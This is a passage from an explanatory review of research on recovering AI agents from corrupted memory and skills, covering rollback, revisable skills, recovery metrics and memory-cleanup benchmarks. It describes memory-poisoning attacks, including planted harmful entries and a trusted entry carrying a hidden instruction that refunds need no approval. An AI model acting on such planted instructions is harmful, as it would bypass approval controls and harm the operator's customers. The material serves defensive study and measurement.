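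One of the 82 tasks shows why the choice of snapshot matters. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and leave six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. Without rollback, it ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files, and it couldn't recreate them exactly. When it restarted from the beginning with notes, it got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to a point just before the mistake, noted what the setting had done, and completed the task.

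The researchers also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed 15 with AgentRewind and 4 without it.

These tests cover single tasks, so they don't show whether notes would keep a bad skill out of a library for weeks. The agent that failed also writes the note, and a wrong diagnosis in it survives the rollback. The benchmark reduced this risk by identifying a failed requirement after each submission, but nobody told the company's agent about its mistake for nine days. AgentRewind restores only the workspace, so any message the agent sent during the failed attempt stays sent.

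For a stored skill, the operator can keep the failure as a permanent test. Software can use the 03/04 notice to test every new or changed skill that reads dates, however the agent words the skill. The agent never has to read the test, so it can't relearn the old rule from it. But the test wouldn't catch the agent recording "customer A pays late" again, which the operator can prevent only by correcting the payment history.

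### Skills that experience can refute

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, store each skill as a versioned claim that later experience can contradict. Besides a procedure, the skill has conditions for when it applies and a list of criteria that a run should meet. A skill for heating food might require the agent to heat the item before putting it on the table. Let $m_j$ be 1 if a run meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that criterion. The run's score is

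$$q = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The run passes if it has a $q$ of at least 0.7 and breaks no mandatory criterion. The system then compares this verdict with the task's outcome. The criteria may be too loose if a run passes but the task fails, or too strict if the run fails but the task succeeds.

A language model then proposes a revision, which the system checks against stored past runs. The revised criteria must match the outcomes of those runs at least as often as the old ones. They also must not reject a larger number of successful runs, or lower the average of their accuracy on successful runs and their accuracy on failed runs. If the revision passes and keeps the skill's purpose, it becomes the next version.

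With a small model trained alongside the library, Skill-V completed 95.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 85.9% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. On ALFWorld, success was 73.4% with a fixed library and 68.8% when skills were added without revising old ones. Without the check against past runs, success was 75.0%, and the system accepted 46 revisions, 9 of which did worse on the past runs by at least one measure. With the check, it accepted 10.

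These gaps probably overstate what the revisions contribute, because the model and the library change together during training. When the researchers changed only the library, the fully trained model completed 89.0% of tasks with the original skills and 95.3% with the revised ones.

In this design, a new skill goes into use before it has any criteria, so after a revert, a relearned version of a bad skill could influence the agent before anything tests it. The store of past runs is also limited in size, so the runs that contradicted an old version can eventually drop out. Ma and colleagues didn't remove a bad skill and test whether it came back.

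If the date skill only has to produce a valid date, no payment will ever show that it is wrong. A better criterion is that customers usually pay close to the date the skill produces. But a payment can seem late because the agent misread the date or because the customer didn't keep to it, and in the example the agent blamed the customer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task's outcome doesn't show which skill caused it. If many customers paid about a month early or late, that would be clearer evidence of a problem with the date skill.

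### Three measures of recovery

An operator can judge a recovery by how much of the bad content is gone, how much of the good content is left, and whether the bad content stays gone. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, calls these eradication ($ER$), utility retention ($UR$) and re-emergence resistance ($RR$). Each is a number from 0 to 1. He combines them into a score for *recovery completeness*:

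$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the share of bad content removed and the share of good content kept, multiplied by the share of removed content that stays gone. The harmonic mean is low if either of its two shares is low. Suppose a cleanup removes 90% of the bad content and keeps 80% of the good, and 75% of what it removed stays gone. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.7, or about 0.85, and multiplying by 0.75 gives a score of about 0.64.

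The score is a harmonic mean, so it is 0 whenever $ER$ or $UR$ is 0. Doing nothing keeps all the good content but removes nothing bad, so $ER$ is 0. Wiping the store removes everything bad but keeps nothing good, so $UR$ is 0. An ordinary average could give both 0.5.

The single number may not show what went wrong. A cleanup that permanently removes all the bad content but loses 53% of the good content also scores 0.64. Its operator has to rebuild half the store rather than watch for the bad lesson's return, so it is better to report all three values. The score also leaves out the resources the recovery uses, and $RR$ depends on how long the agent keeps learning before someone checks.

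Munirathinam used the score to compare seven cleanup procedures on a store with 30 planted harmful entries of five kinds. The best procedure deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. It could identify those entries because memorywire, a common format for agents' memory operations, has a field for each entry's source. A set of detectors that look for typical attack text and leaked passwords scored only 0.036, because the planted entries looked like plausible facts.

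Deleting by source removed four of the five kinds completely and none of the fifth. If each kind had six entries, $ER$ was 0.8, and the score could have been as high as 0.89. In that case, the procedure must also have lost good entries or let bad ones return. The test is small, and Munirathinam notes that he built both the benchmark and the winning tool.

The result also doesn't apply to the date skill. The agent wrote that skill while doing ordinary work, so its source is trusted, and deleting untrusted entries would leave it in place. For an agent's own mistakes, the operator needs a dependency graph instead.

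### Entries that mix good and bad content

The fifth kind of entry in Munirathinam's test came from a trusted source and was true except for a harmful instruction. For example, an entry might include the true and useful fact that Customer C's invoices go to the Leeds office, then add the harmful instruction that refunds to C need no approval.

The only automatic procedures that removed any of these instructions also destroyed the good content, because the procedures accept or reject whole entries. Keeping the entry about customer C leaves the refund instruction active, but deleting the entry loses the address. When an entry from a trusted source looks suspicious, Munirathinam's tool therefore withholds it until a person has reviewed it. He suggests removing only the harmful words as a future solution. That should be easy for customer C's entry, but harder for a summary in which a wrong date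 has affected several sentences.

Liu and colleagues lower an entry's influence gradually instead of deleting it. Their method, DREAM, gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies its score in searches. It adds small random changes to the numbers that represent an entry in the search index and treats the entry as suspicious if it reacts unusually. The weight of a suspicious entry then shrinks at the rate

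$$\lambda = \lambda_0 (1 + k s)(1 - c)$$

where $s$ measures suspicion, $c$ measures how useful the entry has been, and $\lambda_0$ and $k$ are settings. In tests on an agent for medical records, this cut the success rate of one type of attack by more than 95%.

Lowering the weight of a mixed entry still weakens its true part along with the false one. The method also protects entries that seem useful. The date skill read about 38 of 60 dates correctly and nobody complained for nine days, so its $c$ would probably be high and its weight would hardly fall.

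### How rarely anyone measures recovery

Few researchers have tested whether an agent recovers. None of the 435 works in the June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues reported how often recovery succeeded after stored state had gone wrong, or what it cost. Only 27 have a rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The share with rollback rose from zero among works before 2025 to 9.5% among those from 2026. The survey also found no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent.

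These counts come from a selected sample. Most of the 27 works may also be about the easiest kind of rollback, restoring an agent's own state, so the figure is weak evidence of how many agents could deal with a payment already made.

Later experiments have begun to measure recovery. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, had agents store harmful content in the course of ordinary tasks, then asked them to clean up their memories. The request was the same in every case and didn't name the harmful entry. The researchers ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of a model, a harness and a memory system, and averaged the results over the cases in which the harmful content had entered memory:

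| Result of the cleanup | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Harmful content gone | 86.3% |
| All the required good memories kept | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

In about 30% of cases, the agent removed the harmful content but lost something it needed. Counting only removals would make the cleanup look much better than it was. The share of complete successes ranged from 21.2% to 93.3%, and both extremes came from the same memory system (A-MEM) with different harnesses and models. An operator therefore has to test the memory system, harness and model together. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, and most of the judging was done by a language model that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

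MemSecBench covers the first two measures of recovery but not the third, re-emergence, because it only compares the memory before and after the cleanup. The MemPoison deletion test by Gao and colleagues, in which over 90% of answers became clean, and the contamination experiment by Shang and colleagues also measured results without further learning. To measure re-emergence, researchers would have to let the agent keep learning from its old records and new work, then check both its behavior and its new entries. They would need to repeat this several times, because a lesson that doesn't return in one run may return in the next.
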